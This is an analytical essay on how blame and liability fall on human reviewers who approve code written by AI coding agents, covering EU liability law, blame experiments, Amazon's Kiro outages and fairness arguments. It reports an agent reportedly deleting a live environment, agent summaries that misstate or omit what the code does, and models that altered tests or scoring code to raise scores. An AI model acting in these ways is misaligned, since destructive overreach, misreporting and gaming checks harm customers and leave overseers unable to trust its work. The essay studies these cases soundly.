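An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it when the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that arises after the sale if it still controls the software, for example through updates. It can't exclude its liability to the injured person by contract.

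Suppose an agent writes an update for a home heating controller, an engineer approves it, and the controller overheats and burns down a kitchen. The homeowner would claim against the company that made the controller, because the directive applies to businesses in the supply chain, such as manufacturers, component makers and importers, not to their employees. The engineer's approval might be evidence of how the company works, but the homeowner wouldn't need to show that the engineer was at fault.

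The directive covers makers of defective components, which can include software. It is less clear whether an agent's vendor "makes" a component when the agent writes code to a customer's instructions, and courts will have to decide. The homeowner has little reason to wait for an answer, since she can claim against the manufacturer.

The directive almost certainly wouldn't cover the double charge. It compensates people for injury, property damage and the loss or corruption of data that they don't use professionally, but not for purely financial losses such as paying a bill twice. Companies can't claim under it for their own losses, so the subscription company couldn't use it to recover the refunds from the vendor.

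The EU's AI Act is even less relevant to most code review. It requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but Farrag and Saber note that nothing in the Act's classification places coding agents among those systems. Where the duty does apply, the organisation owes it, so an employer couldn't satisfy it just by putting a reviewer's name on each change.

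### What can still reach the approver

Seemann (2026), in *Releasing AI-generated software*, imagines a judge telling a developer that the court can't send a language model to prison but can sentence the person who signed off on the release. He cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a precedent, in which individual developers were among those who took the blame.

The precedent doesn't fit a reviewer who makes an honest mistake in checking somebody else's code. An American court sentenced James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer, to 40 months in prison in 2017 after he pleaded guilty to conspiring to deceive regulators and customers. People can be charged with criminal negligence when someone dies, as the Uber driver was, but missing a billing error is far less serious.

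Regulators sometimes punish individuals too, but they have reason to pursue people more senior than code reviewers. In 2023 the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 over a failed computer migration in 2018. Unlike most code reviewers, he held a senior role with specific legal duties, and the regulator found that he had not taken reasonable steps to supervise a supplier.

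Seemann also compares software with cars. In June 2026, the Danish traffic authority approved Tesla's supervised self-driving system on the condition that the driver remains responsible. Like the American rule for pilots, this condition assigns responsibility to an individual before anything goes wrong. No general law does the same for people who approve code.

Freelancers and people who work alone are more exposed to liability than employed reviewers. A developer who uses an agent to build software for her own clients is the vendor's customer, the requester and often the approver as well. The vendor's terms bind her personally, and her clients can claim against her unless she works through a company or has limited her liability. But she also chooses the agent, the deadline and the amount of testing, so she often has far more control than an employed reviewer.

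An employer has much more freedom to discipline an employee than to recover damages from them. Seemann thinks a scapegoat usually faces nothing worse than dismissal if the problem stays inside the organisation. In most of the United States, an employer could dismiss the approver over the double charge without proving that a careful reviewer would have caught it. In Britain, an employee with enough service can challenge a dismissal, and a tribunal would ask whether the employer had investigated properly and acted reasonably. It could also consider the approver's workload and how the employer treated her colleagues.

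Most penalties for a reviewer are milder than legal liability and harder to challenge. A manager can pass her over for promotion or reduce her bonus, and colleagues may trust her reviews less. On a public project, anyone, including a future employer, can find her name beside the faulty change. None of this requires a contract that makes her liable or a court that finds her negligent.

For the billing change, the company will almost certainly pay for the refunds, and the vendor will probably pay nothing. The approver might have to explain her decision or accept a formal warning. The company would have to prove a case against her to make her repay the money, but in many workplaces it could warn her based on her name in the record alone.

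## Whom people blame when an approved change fails

The manager could give the approver a warning over the double charge, but he might not. Elish's idea implies that people will blame the human nearest to a failure more than that person's control over it warrants. The accidents Elish describes can't test this, because she chose them to illustrate the idea. Researchers can test part of it by giving people two versions of a story that differ only in whether a person or a machine made the mistake.

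### Experiments with two drivers

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, ran three experiments with 786, 382 and 586 participants. In every story, a car kills a pedestrian. The cars most relevant here have a main driver and a second driver who watches and can take over. Either can be a person or a machine. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame and how far each had caused the death. The researchers combined these two ratings because they didn't differ significantly, and also combined the ratings of a machine driver with those of the company behind it.

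In some stories, the car is on a safe course until the second driver swerves into the pedestrian. Participants blamed whoever had made the mistake. A driver who erred scored about 63 points more than one who hadn't in the first study and 56 more in the second. Whether that driver was a person or a machine made no significant difference, so people don't simply prefer to blame a human.

In other stories, both drivers make a mistake. The main driver heads for the pedestrian, and the second driver fails to step in. These stories are closer to the billing case, where an agent wrote faulty code and a reviewer let it through. The table gives the average ratings for these stories in the second study. The figures for people are calculated from the study's regression results.

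| Car | Main driver | Second driver |
|---|---|---|
| A person drives and a machine watches | Person: 73 | Machine: 49 |
| A machine drives and a person watches | Machine: 60 | Person: 70 |

The second row most resembles code review. Participants blamed the person who failed to step in about 11 points more than the machine that was driving at the pedestrian. In the first study, human main drivers also received about 17 points more blame than machines in the same role.

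Awad and colleagues attribute the gap to a drop in the machine's blame. In the first study, a machine main driver received a blame score of 68 when another machine was watching and 57 when a person was watching, although it did the same thing in both stories. This result bears most directly on one of the four tests for a moral crumple zone, whether the designer is shielded. It is weaker evidence that the person got too much blame, because nobody has an independent measure of how much each driver deserved.

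Part of the drop may also have an innocent explanation. If one company built both machine drivers, it was behind both mistakes, but it was behind only one when a person was watching. That doesn't explain why people scored higher than machines in the same role. A belief that machines are less capable doesn't explain it either, because participants rated the two as equally competent.

The third study didn't find the gap. Its drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, and when both drivers made the worse choice, participants rated people and machines about the same. When just one driver made the worse choice, that choice added only about 12 points to the driver's rating, so participants may not have seen it as a clear mistake. Perhaps people favour the machine only when both parties have clearly made a mistake. If so, the approver would be more at risk over code that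 submits a payment twice on consecutive lines than over a fault that appears only when the payment provider is slow.

Participants also gave some blame to people who had no part in the driving, such as the occupant of a fully autonomous car. This seems to fit Elish's idea, which predicts blame without control. But they also gave some blame to the makers of ordinary cars, so they may just have spread a little blame over everyone the researchers asked about.

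Awad and colleagues cite the first fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, in May 2016, as evidence from outside the laboratory. Neither the driver nor the software braked for a white trailer against a bright sky. The press focused on the driver, including a rumour that he had been watching a Harry Potter film, though investigators found no evidence of this. The crash fits their results, but they also cite it as a reason for their study, and one crash can't confirm a pattern.

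### When the AI takes the blame

Other experiments suggest that an AI system can reduce the blame placed on the person who uses it. In *AI as a Moral Crumple Zone*, Hohenstein and Jung (2020) had people hold text conversations, some with AI-suggested replies. When a conversation went badly, participants assigned some of the responsibility to the AI and less to the other person than they did without AI suggestions.

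The two results are compatible if blame depends on the role a human plays. The second driver's job in the car was to catch mistakes, while the partner in the chat seemed to be acting under the AI's influence. An approver resembles the second driver. The colleague who requested the billing change might resemble the chat partner, since he can say the agent led him to submit it. If so, "the agent wrote it" could excuse him more than it excuses the approver, even though he chose the task and could have tested the result. This is a guess, because neither experiment included both a requester and an approver.

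Experiments on medicine have tested a more formal judgment, whether a doctor should be legally liable. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which a doctor's treatment decision harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants were less likely to judge the doctor liable for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. Rejecting a recommendation for unusual care gave doctors no similar protection.

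A second opinion from an AI system can also increase the blame placed on the human. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. Jurors were more likely to side with the patient if an AI system had found the abnormality than if the system had missed it too.

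If managers think like these jurors, they would blame an approver who merged the billing change over an AI reviewer's warning more than if the company had never bought the tool. That seems reasonable when the warning is specific, but less so when the tool raises many false alarms, because a reviewer who dismisses fifty false warnings and then a correct one looks reckless only to someone who doesn't know about the first fifty.

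### Amazon's explanation of the Kiro outage

Software companies rarely publish enough about a failure to show whom they blamed, but Amazon has given its own account of two episodes. Amazon is an unusual case because it both sells the coding agent Kiro and employs engineers who use it.

In February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that a system used by customers of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had been down for 13 hours in mid-December after engineers let Amazon's AI agent Kiro make changes. A Reuters summary in The Standard says the agent reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The *Financial Times* relied on unnamed sources and counted at least two outages involving Amazon's AI tools.

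In a rebuttal that GeekWire identifies as *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The company said the event affected one service, which customers use to track their AWS spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It called the claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false". But TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon didn't confirm or deny that Kiro had deleted the environment.

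Amazon argued that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company said Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the employee involved had "broader permissions than expected".

This is a good argument about permissions. Anyone with that much access could have deleted the environment, and tighter access would have stopped a careless engineer as well as an agent. But it doesn't explain why the deletion happened, if it did. If an engineer doing the same job by hand would have left the environment alone, the agent's choice was one of the causes, and "not AI" is wrong.

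"User error" also leaves open which user made the error. The employee who ran Kiro may not have been the person who set up the access controls. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands on live systems without peer review. If she is right, whoever decided how much access to give Amazon's engineers made the important mistake.

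The explanation protected Kiro's reputation, which serves Amazon's commercial interests. But Amazon says it also added "numerous safeguards", including mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. It would have had little reason to do this if it thought one employee was the whole problem. The new rule also means that a peer reviewer may be involved in the next failure, and whether they can prevent it depends on how much time and information Amazon gives them.

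Engadget also reports that Amazon's leaders had set a goal of 80% weekly use for Kiro and were tracking adoption. The target is relevant to how much choice engineers had, though it doesn't show that anyone ran the agent carelessly. In a later memo to the company's engineers, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) called measures such as AI adoption, token usage and numbers of code changes "deeply flawed". Terkowitz prefers to measure long-term outcomes, but says the flawed measures have so far correlated well with them.

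### The March outages and a disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in a week, according to the *Financial Times*. During one of them, customers couldn't check out for about six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts that the newspaper saw two versions of a document prepared for a meeting about the site's problems. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months, and the second left this out. CNBC reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible, had written that safeguards for generative AI weren't fully established. He planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the site.

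The *Financial Times* also reported a new approval rule. According to *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026), the rule requires senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. This would put senior engineers in a similar position to the approver of the billing change. But Amazon says that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools are false, so it's unclear whether the rule exists. Treadwell's phrase "controlled friction" doesn't show that it does, because a company can slow down risky changes in other ways, such as by requiring more tests.

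Amazon also disputed the cause. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki".

That account resembles the stories in which both drivers err. A tool gave bad advice, a person acted on it, and Amazon called the result "user error" and its cause "unrelated to AI". The engineer could perhaps have checked the advice, but by Amazon's own description, the advice and the outdated wiki were both part of what went wrong.

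Amazon may have meant that the important failure was the lack of containment, since it said in the same sentence that its systems allowed the error "to have broader impact than it should have". On this more generous reading, the company was accepting a good deal of responsibility itself.

### Whether anyone punished an approver

Neither Amazon's two statements nor Roytburg's and Rogelberg's reports name an engineer or mention discipline, though Amazon may still have punished someone. Amazon says it reviews incidents through a process called Correction of Error to learn from them, but that doesn't reveal what happened afterwards to the people involved.

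The two episodes also can't show whether companies usually punish approvers. Nobody has publicly identified a reviewer who approved the December change, and Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access only afterwards. In the March episode, Amazon described an engineer who acted on advice, not someone who had approved a colleague's work. In both cases, Amazon described a failure involving an AI tool as a user's error, but also changed its own systems or guidance.

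### From cars and clinics to code review

The car experiments resemble code review in one important way, because in both a machine makes a mistake that a person could have stopped but didn't. Otherwise the match is poor. People may want to find someone at fault more when a pedestrian dies than when a payment is duplicated, so they might be more lenient towards an approver. But an approver takes a deliberate step that leaves her name on the record, while the second driver fails to act, and this might make people harsher towards the approver.

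The people who judge the approver also differ from Awad and colleagues' participants, who had no stake in the crash. Her manager may have set the three hours she had for the review. Colleagues who use agents every day may be more forgiving, because they know how easy it is to miss a fault in 1,800 lines. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, a company that sells code-scanning tools. It found that 96% of respondents didn't trust AI code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it. A manager could use the first figure to argue that the approver knew the risk, and the approver could use the second to argue that she did no worse than many of her peers.

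Researchers also tell participants who made a mistake, which an incident inquiry often has to find out. In the car stories, the second driver could have stepped in and didn't. A manager who assumes that the approver also made a mistake is assuming much of what the inquiry should establish.

The evidence from cars and medicine makes it plausible that approvers take too much of the blame, but it doesn't show how often or by how much. A more direct experiment would give engineers and managers the story of the double charge, varying whether a colleague or an agent wrote the code and whether the approver had one hour or ten to review it. Participants would rate how much they blamed the approver, the requester, the manager who set the workload and the vendor. If they blamed the approver almost as much when she had only one hour, they would be giving little weight to her lack of control. If they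 blamed her more when an agent wrote the code, with the hours unchanged, that would suggest an effect specific to automation.

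## Is "you merged it, you own it" fair? The argument and its premises

If managers in such an experiment blamed the approver as much with one hour as with ten, that would show how people judge her, but not whether they judge her fairly. For that, the slogan needs an argument. People who repeat it rarely spell one out, but a reasonable version would be:

1. Merging is a free and decisive act. The approver could have refused, and the change would then have stayed out.
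2. Whoever acts freely, with adequate control and knowledge, deserves blame for the foreseeable harm that follows.
3. The approver had adequate control and knowledge, or was at fault for lacking them.
4. So the approver deserves the blame.

This treats approval as the act that lets the change in, although on some teams a colleague or an automatic setting merges it afterwards. That is reasonable where nothing can merge without approval.

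Premise 2 should cover only risks that the approver had no good reason to take. Almost any change might break something, so some harm is almost always foreseeable. Someone who approves an urgent fix during an outage, knowing that it may cause a smaller fault, acts freely and foresees harm, but may well be doing the right thing. With that limit, few people would reject the premise, so the main dispute is about premises 1 and 3.

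The conclusion also goes further than the premises, which would show only that the approver deserves some blame. "The blame" suggests that nobody else deserves any. Refunds are a fixed sum, so each dollar the company pays is a dollar she doesn't, but one person's blame doesn't reduce another's in this way. If her manager recklessly ignored her workload and she was careless with the time she did have, neither's fault cancels the other's.

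### The best case for the slogan

A pull request stays out of the shared code until somebody merges it, so an approver who isn't sure can leave it unmerged. She can read the code, run it and ask the requester what it does. She also accepted the job of reviewing. A surgeon who operated without reading the patient's notes couldn't excuse himself by saying he had many operations that day, because he should have postponed this one.

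*Vibing a Non-Trivial Ghostty Feature* (Hashimoto, 2025) gives a good example of a developer taking responsibility for agent-written code. Hashimoto used an agent to build much of a new update notice for Ghostty, a terminal program. When an agent fixes a bug in a way he can't follow, he removes the fix. "I'm not shipping code I don't understand," he writes. He also threw away one piece of working code because its approach was wrong, and he asks readers never to ship AI-written code without a thorough manual review.

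The developer Armin Ronacher similarly argues in *The Final Bottleneck* (2026) that machines that aren't sentient can never carry responsibility, so people will have to find ways to take responsibility for what they ship. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) quotes an earlier post in which he treats "every line as my responsibility, judged as if I wrote it myself".

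Many developers accept the rule "you merged it, you own it". Ververs and colleagues asked whether a developer who used an agent should be just as accountable for defective code as if they had written it themselves. Among those who answered, 90% of agent users and 94% of the others agreed. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and LinkedIn, and most respondents worked in Germany, so these figures don't represent developers in general. Most respondents also accepted that AI error could be the reason for the defect, so they seem to hold developers accountable even for mistakes the developers didn't make.

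But the question was about the developer who used the agent, usually the requester, and Hashimoto and Ronacher were describing work they had directed themselves. So this mainly supports applying the slogan to requesters.

Ronacher also sees a difficulty with his own position. He imagines support tickets going straight to machines that write fixes and other machines that review them, "for humans to rubber stamp in the morning". He compares this with the textile industry, where the factory took over responsibility for bad cloth from the individual weaver. He thinks accountability for software might move upwards in the same way, though he doesn't yet see how.

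### Whether she was free to refuse

The approver of the billing change was free in one sense, since she clicked the button herself, but a free choice made under pressure can still be excusable. Aristotle discusses a captain who throws his cargo overboard to save his ship in a storm. The captain chooses to do it, but nobody blames him because any sensible person would have done the same.

How far an employer's pressure excuses an approver depends on what would have happened to her if she had refused and on how much harm to other people she risked by approving. If refusing meant an awkward conversation, she has a weak excuse for approving code that could charge thousands of customers twice. She has a better excuse if she would have lost her job, though even that wouldn't excuse approving code that might kill somebody.

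Suppose the subscription company expects each reviewer to clear twelve pull requests a week, and managers bring up any shortfall when they discuss pay. On the earlier estimate, the approver can properly check only about three of average size in that time. To approve nothing unchecked, she would have to hold back the other nine every week. She can send back any one pull request without much trouble, but that doesn't mean she is free to refuse most of them.

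Defenders of the slogan tend to think about the single click, where she was free. The quota restricts the total.

It doesn't take away all her choices, though. She could have spent her three hours on the changes that handled money and skimmed the ones that adjusted button colours. She could also have told her manager that she couldn't keep up. If she did, and he told her to carry on, he accepted the risk knowingly and most of the responsibility for it moved to him. If she could safely have told him and didn't, she is partly responsible for his not knowing. (The pay discussions make her silence easier to understand.)

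Premise 1 also requires that her approval made the difference. If she had refused, the manager might have reassigned the change to a colleague with the same quota, who might have approved it that evening. "Someone else would have done it" is a poor excuse for carelessness, because the colleague could say the same about her. But it is another reason to doubt that warning only her would protect customers.

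The people in charge of a project can decide how much work reaches them, which an employed reviewer usually can't do. Ronacher mentions a project called Pi, which automatically closes pull requests unless they come from trusted people.

An employer who says reviewers are free to refuse a change can check by looking at what happened to the last few who did. If nobody has refused one all year, either the code was unusually good or reviewers didn't feel free to refuse it.

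### Ignorance that is her own fault

The approver didn't know that the billing change would charge customers twice, but under premise 3 she may have been at fault for not knowing. Philosophers call this culpable ignorance, and they often trace it to something the person did or failed to do earlier. A driver who sets off without scraping the frost from his windscreen can't defend himself by saying he didn't see the cyclist.

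To make the same case against the approver, her employer would have to show that she should have made a particular check, that she could reasonably have made it in the circumstances, and that it would probably have revealed the fault.

She could be faulted for not opening the tests, which might have taken her ten minutes. She would have found no test for a payment provider that is slow to respond. This would have shown her that nobody had ruled out a double charge, but it wouldn't have revealed the fault. So she may be culpably ignorant of the gap in the tests without being culpably ignorant of the fault itself. And she would have noticed the gap only if she had thought about slow payments, which is less likely if she didn't know the billing service well.

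Her ignorance may also result from how she planned her week. If she divided her time evenly between twelve changes without considering which was most dangerous, she made a bad choice that she could easily have avoided. But the manager who set her hours can be culpably ignorant too. He didn't know the billing change was faulty, but he could have found out in a minute or two that she had only three hours to read 4,800 lines.

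On the demanding view of blame, a reviewer is to blame for a mistake made in ignorance only if her ignorance traces back to an earlier choice that she knew was wrong at the time. Few hurried reviewers think that clearly, so this view would excuse most of them. It would also excuse most other careless people, including the manager, which is a reason to doubt it. But anyone who rejects the view in order to blame the reviewer has to reject it for the manager too.

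Luck also affects who gets blamed. If 2% of changes fail, a reviewer who skims fifty of them and catches nothing will let in one failure on average. She was equally careless each time, but people usually wait until the failure to remind her that she owns what she merged. If skimming deserves blame, the company should look for it before anything goes wrong. A company that acts only on failures can treat two equally careless reviewers very differently.

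### The responsibility gap

Perhaps nobody had enough control over the agent to deserve blame for what it wrote. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) makes a general argument of this kind about machines that learn.

Normally, he writes, the operator is responsible for what a machine does while it works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. The operating manual makes this fair, because the operator can learn from it how the machine will behave and so has control over it. For example, a man who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

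Machines that learn upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that records which terrain is hard to cross and uses those records to choose its route. If it drives into a hole, the operator didn't command it to go there, and the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle acted on experience it had gathered on Mars. Matthias concludes that in a growing class of such cases, nobody has enough control to take responsibility.

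If coding agents created the same gap, the approver would escape blame along with everybody else. But unlike the vehicle's turn towards the hole, an agent's code is a fixed text that somebody can read before it runs, so the approver doesn't have to predict what the agent will write.

Matthias considers a similar solution for a system that diagnoses lung cancer, in which a human expert verifies every diagnosis and takes responsibility for it. He calls this the "trivial solution" and rejects it because the system is meant for places that have no such expert. He adds that if every machine could have an expert controlling it, nobody would need the machine.

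Code approval is more or less the solution he rejected. His last remark is too strong here, since checking work often takes less time than doing it, and a company can save a good deal of time even if somebody reads everything the agent writes. But the saving shrinks if the reader has to understand the code as well as its author would have. Martian Software's essay points out that writing code largely forced people to understand it, so they never had to set aside separate time for that. When an agent writes the code, someone still has to spend that time. If the company pays for an agent but not for the hours needed to understand its work, the shortfall results from the budget, and the people who set the budget can answer for it.

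On Matthias's account, a manual makes the operator responsible because she can learn from it what to expect. A defender of the slogan might reply that vendors' warnings to check the output serve the same purpose. But a general warning that the code may contain errors doesn't identify which errors the approver should look for, so it shifts the risk to her employer and gives her very little control.

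Some faults will still get past competent reviewers and good tests. Matthias notes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society blames no one and spreads the cost, for example through taxes and insurance. The subscription company could likewise pay the refunds and blame no one. But whoever chose the agent knew it would sometimes make mistakes, even if nobody could have predicted this one, so they can be responsible for how well the company prepared. Similarly, Matthias thinks the maker of a learning lift that strands a passenger can't fairly be held responsible for that one wait, but might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings.

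### Meaningful human control

Philosophers have tried to specify what kind of control would prevent responsibility gaps. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed their account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) in response to the debate about autonomous weapons. An army could claim human control because an operator was somewhere in the "kill chain". According to *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, critics found this requirement far too loose because the operator might know little about the situation, have only a short time to decide, and be biased by the way the system presented information.

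A recorded approval can be loose in the same way. In *(No) Separation of Concerns*, a review of 33 philosophy papers on AI agents, Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026) state that approving a pull request is not the same as controlling it. They leave open whether approving a large pull request could count as meaningful control in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's sense.

That sense involves two conditions, which *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study with doctors, quotes and explains. The first, tracking, is that a system must be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". The second, tracing, is that what the system does must be traceable to a proper moral understanding by at least one person who designs it or interacts with it.

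For the billing change, the system includes the agent, the automated checks, the review and the release. One relevant moral reason is that people shouldn't pay twice for the same thing. If a test for duplicate payments had blocked the merge, the system would have responded to that reason. But code that charged people twice could still go through, so the system failed to track that reason.

The system did respond to other reasons. It moved twelve changes through review in a week, which was the quota's purpose. *Many roads lead to Rome* notes that applying the tracking condition means deciding which moral reasons count, and whose. A release process can closely follow a manager's wish for speed while doing little for the customers.

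Someone other than the approver could satisfy the tracing condition. If the engineer who designed the billing checks understood how payments fail and knew that people were relying on her, the condition might have been met even though the approver read only a quarter of the change. It probably wasn't met if the requester didn't read the code, nobody had thought about slow payments, and the approver assumed the tests covered them.

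Whether approving a large pull request counts as meaningful control depends heavily on the checks and reading behind the approval. The billing approval didn't count, because neither the checks nor the reading could be expected to catch a serious fault. Approval of a large change might count if good tests covered the dangerous parts and the approver knew what she still had to check herself.

These conditions don't settle how much blame she deserves. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that a system can track reasons to varying degrees, so there is no obvious point at which control becomes adequate. A careless approver is also still to blame for her own carelessness, even when the process is badly controlled. But the conditions rule out one argument for premise 3, that she had control because her approval was required.

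### A defence that doesn't depend on blame

Even if the approver didn't deserve blame for the double charge, the slogan could still be a useful rule. A city can fine drivers for parking illegally without thinking they are bad people. Similarly, a company might defend the rule by saying that somebody has to answer for each change, that an agent can't, and that people take more care over things they own.

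The need for an answer is the best of these reasons, but it supports only answerability, not anything harsher. Danjou suggests that people who ship something without fully reviewing it should say "I didn't read this closely enough". He prefers this to blaming the model because it points to things a team can fix, such as its tests or its review process. An approver can give this answer without being punished.

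The premise that an agent can't answer for its work is also true. Danjou compares agents to calculators. Nobody says "me and my calculator got the wrong answer", because everyone knows that the person chose the inputs and owns the answer. The comparison fits the requester well, since the requester gave the agent its task. The approver is more like a colleague who looks over the sum afterwards. Ruling out the calculator doesn't show that the approver should answer for the result instead of the person who pressed the keys.

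The argument about care could help a company choose between them. The 1996 experiments on automation bias are some evidence that accountability makes people check more. But if the purpose is to prevent harm, the company should hold accountable whoever can prevent the most harm for the least money, who may or may not be the approver. Lawyers and economists call this person the cheapest cost avoider, a term associated with the legal scholar Guido Calabresi.

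### Who can avoid the harm most cheaply

Suppose that 2% of changes to the billing service fail and that each failure costs the company $60,000. The expected loss is then $1,200 a change. (All the figures in this calculation are invented.)

A proper reading of an 1,800-line change takes four and a half hours at the approver's assumed speed, which costs $450 at $100 an hour. If it catches 40% of the failures, it saves $480, or $30 more than it costs. An engineer could instead spend 30 hours building a thorough test of the payment process, at a cost of $3,000. If the test catches 80% of the failures, it saves $960 on every change from then on.

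| Number of billing changes | Net saving from reading each one | Net saving from the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30 | –$2,040 |
| 4 | $120 | $840 |
| 12 | $360 | $8,520 |

Reading is the better choice for a single change. The test recovers its cost on the fourth change, and from then on testing is a much cheaper way for the company to avoid harm.

The approver can't easily make that choice, because thirty hours is ten weeks of her review time and she would have to review nothing else during those weeks. But the manager, or whoever plans the billing team's work, can assign an engineer to the test. So if ownership is meant to motivate care, that person should also own the double charge, probably more than the approver does.

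The test also makes careful reading worth less, because it leaves an expected loss of only $240 a change. Even a reader who caught every failure the test missed would save just that $240, at a cost of $450. A company with these costs would waste money by telling its approver to read every line, though it might still want her to spend half an hour on whatever the test couldn't cover.

These results depend on the figures, and the case for reading is especially sensitive to them. If reading caught 30% of the failures instead of 40%, it would save $360 a change, which is less than it costs. If a failure cost $600,000, reading would save $4,800 a change without the test. With the test, reading would still be worthwhile if it caught 40% of the remaining failures, since that would save $960 a change.

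The 80% figure is optimistic for software in general. It makes sense only if someone can describe most kinds of billing failure in advance and the engineer keeps the test up to date. Cheong and colleagues point out that passing tests are weaker evidence when an agent can edit the tests, and they cite a report that advanced models had altered tests or scoring code to raise their scores.

The $60,000 includes only what the company pays. If a fault exposed customers' medical records, much of the harm would fall on people whose losses don't appear in the company's accounts. A company that counted only its own costs would spend too little on both reading and testing.

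Being the cheapest cost avoider also doesn't make someone blameworthy. A new employee might be able to prevent a failure by mentioning something odd she noticed, but if nobody told her that it mattered, she has done nothing wrong by staying quiet. A company can use the calculation to assign responsibility for future changes, but not to determine who behaved badly over the last one.

Putting all the pressure on the approver could backfire. If she gets a warning for every failure and no credit for useful changes that merge on time, she has good reason to delay sound work. If she also has a quota, she can't delay it, and the pressure mostly makes her anxious.

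### Five cases

In the first case, a requester submits a 30-line change that accidentally removes the check that people are logged in before they download invoices. The diff shows the deleted lines. The approver has an hour free, sees that the automated checks passed and approves the change without reading it. At her usual speed, reading it properly would have taken under five minutes and cost about $7.50. She was free to refuse, she could easily have found the fault, and she had no good reason not to look. The slogan is fair to her, and she deserves blame, though the requester deserves some too if he submitted the change without looking at it.

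The billing change under a quota is harder to judge. The approver could refuse one change but not most of them, and she might not have found the fault even if she had spent all three hours on it, so she shouldn't take the main blame for the double charge. But if she reviewed a billing change no more carefully than a change to a button's position, she made a poor decision that the quota didn't force on her, and her manager should be able to ask her about it. He should also have to explain the quota, and if she had already warned him about it, he is more to blame than she is.

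Next, suppose the agent's summary of the billing change is false. The payment provider ignores a second request if it has the same reference number as the first. According to the summary, every retry reuses the original number, but the code creates a new one each time. The approver believes the summary and spends her 67 minutes on other parts of the change.

If a colleague had written that sentence without checking it, he would deserve much of the blame. The agent can't deserve any, but it doesn't follow that the approver deserves more. Her fault depends on how easily she could have checked the claim and whether she had reason to doubt it. Looking up where the code creates the reference number might take two minutes, and customers' money depended on the answer, so she was somewhat careless. She was more careless if she knew that the agent's summaries had been wrong before. If the requester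 submitted the summary under his own account without checking it, he was at least as careless as she was, and he had a better chance to find out what the agent had done.

A summary can also mislead by leaving something out. Cheong and colleagues give the example of an agent that adds a feature and also decides how long to keep users' data. If the summary doesn't mention this decision, the approver has no claim to check and would have to notice it in the diff herself. If she misses it, she is less at fault than if she had accepted a false statement she could have checked.

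"You merged it, you own it" is fairest to a solo developer who chose the agent, set the task and approved the result. Hashimoto spent about eight hours on his update notice, in 16 sessions with the agent. When the agent repeatedly failed to fix a bug in the title bar, he changed the design so that the notice could appear elsewhere. The feature went first to people who had chosen to run early versions. Nobody else decided how long he could take or when to stop, so if the feature had failed badly because he hadn't read the code, he could hardly have blamed his workload.

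But a developer can own the result without reading every line. Peter Steinberger, another developer whose posts Ververs and colleagues studied, says he no longer reads most of his code, though he knows how the system fits together. He can't plead ignorance if an unread line fails, since he knows he is taking that risk. Whether he deserves blame depends on who would be hurt and whether they had agreed to the risk, which is easy to justify in a hobby project but much harder in a clinic's booking system. A solo developer who can't judge the code at all, and sells it to a clinic anyway, is at fault from the start for taking on work they can't check.

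In the last case, the company requires two approvals for billing changes. The first approver reads the change and accepts it. The second sees her approval, skims the diff and accepts it too. If the company had asked her to check the payment logic and him to check security, he could reasonably rely on her for the payment logic. But if it wanted two independent readings, he didn't do his job. Her approval doesn't halve his blame, because he was as careless as he would have been as the only approver.

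The rule may have been a poor one, though. On the invented figures, two independent readings would catch 64% of failures, if each reader had the same chance of finding any given fault. The second reading would save another $288 but cost $450. If the second approver skims because everyone on the team can see that another full reading is rarely worth the time, he should still say openly that he skimmed, since other people will take his approval to mean that he read the change. But whoever made the rule should have told him what to look for that the first approver wouldn't.

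## Ways to share responsibility between approver, employer and vendor

A company has to decide what an approval is for before it can tell a second approver what to look for. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) write in *Humans in the Loop* that when policymakers require a person to take part in an automated decision, they rarely say what they want that person to do, so nobody can tell afterwards whether she improved anything.

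### What the approver is there to do

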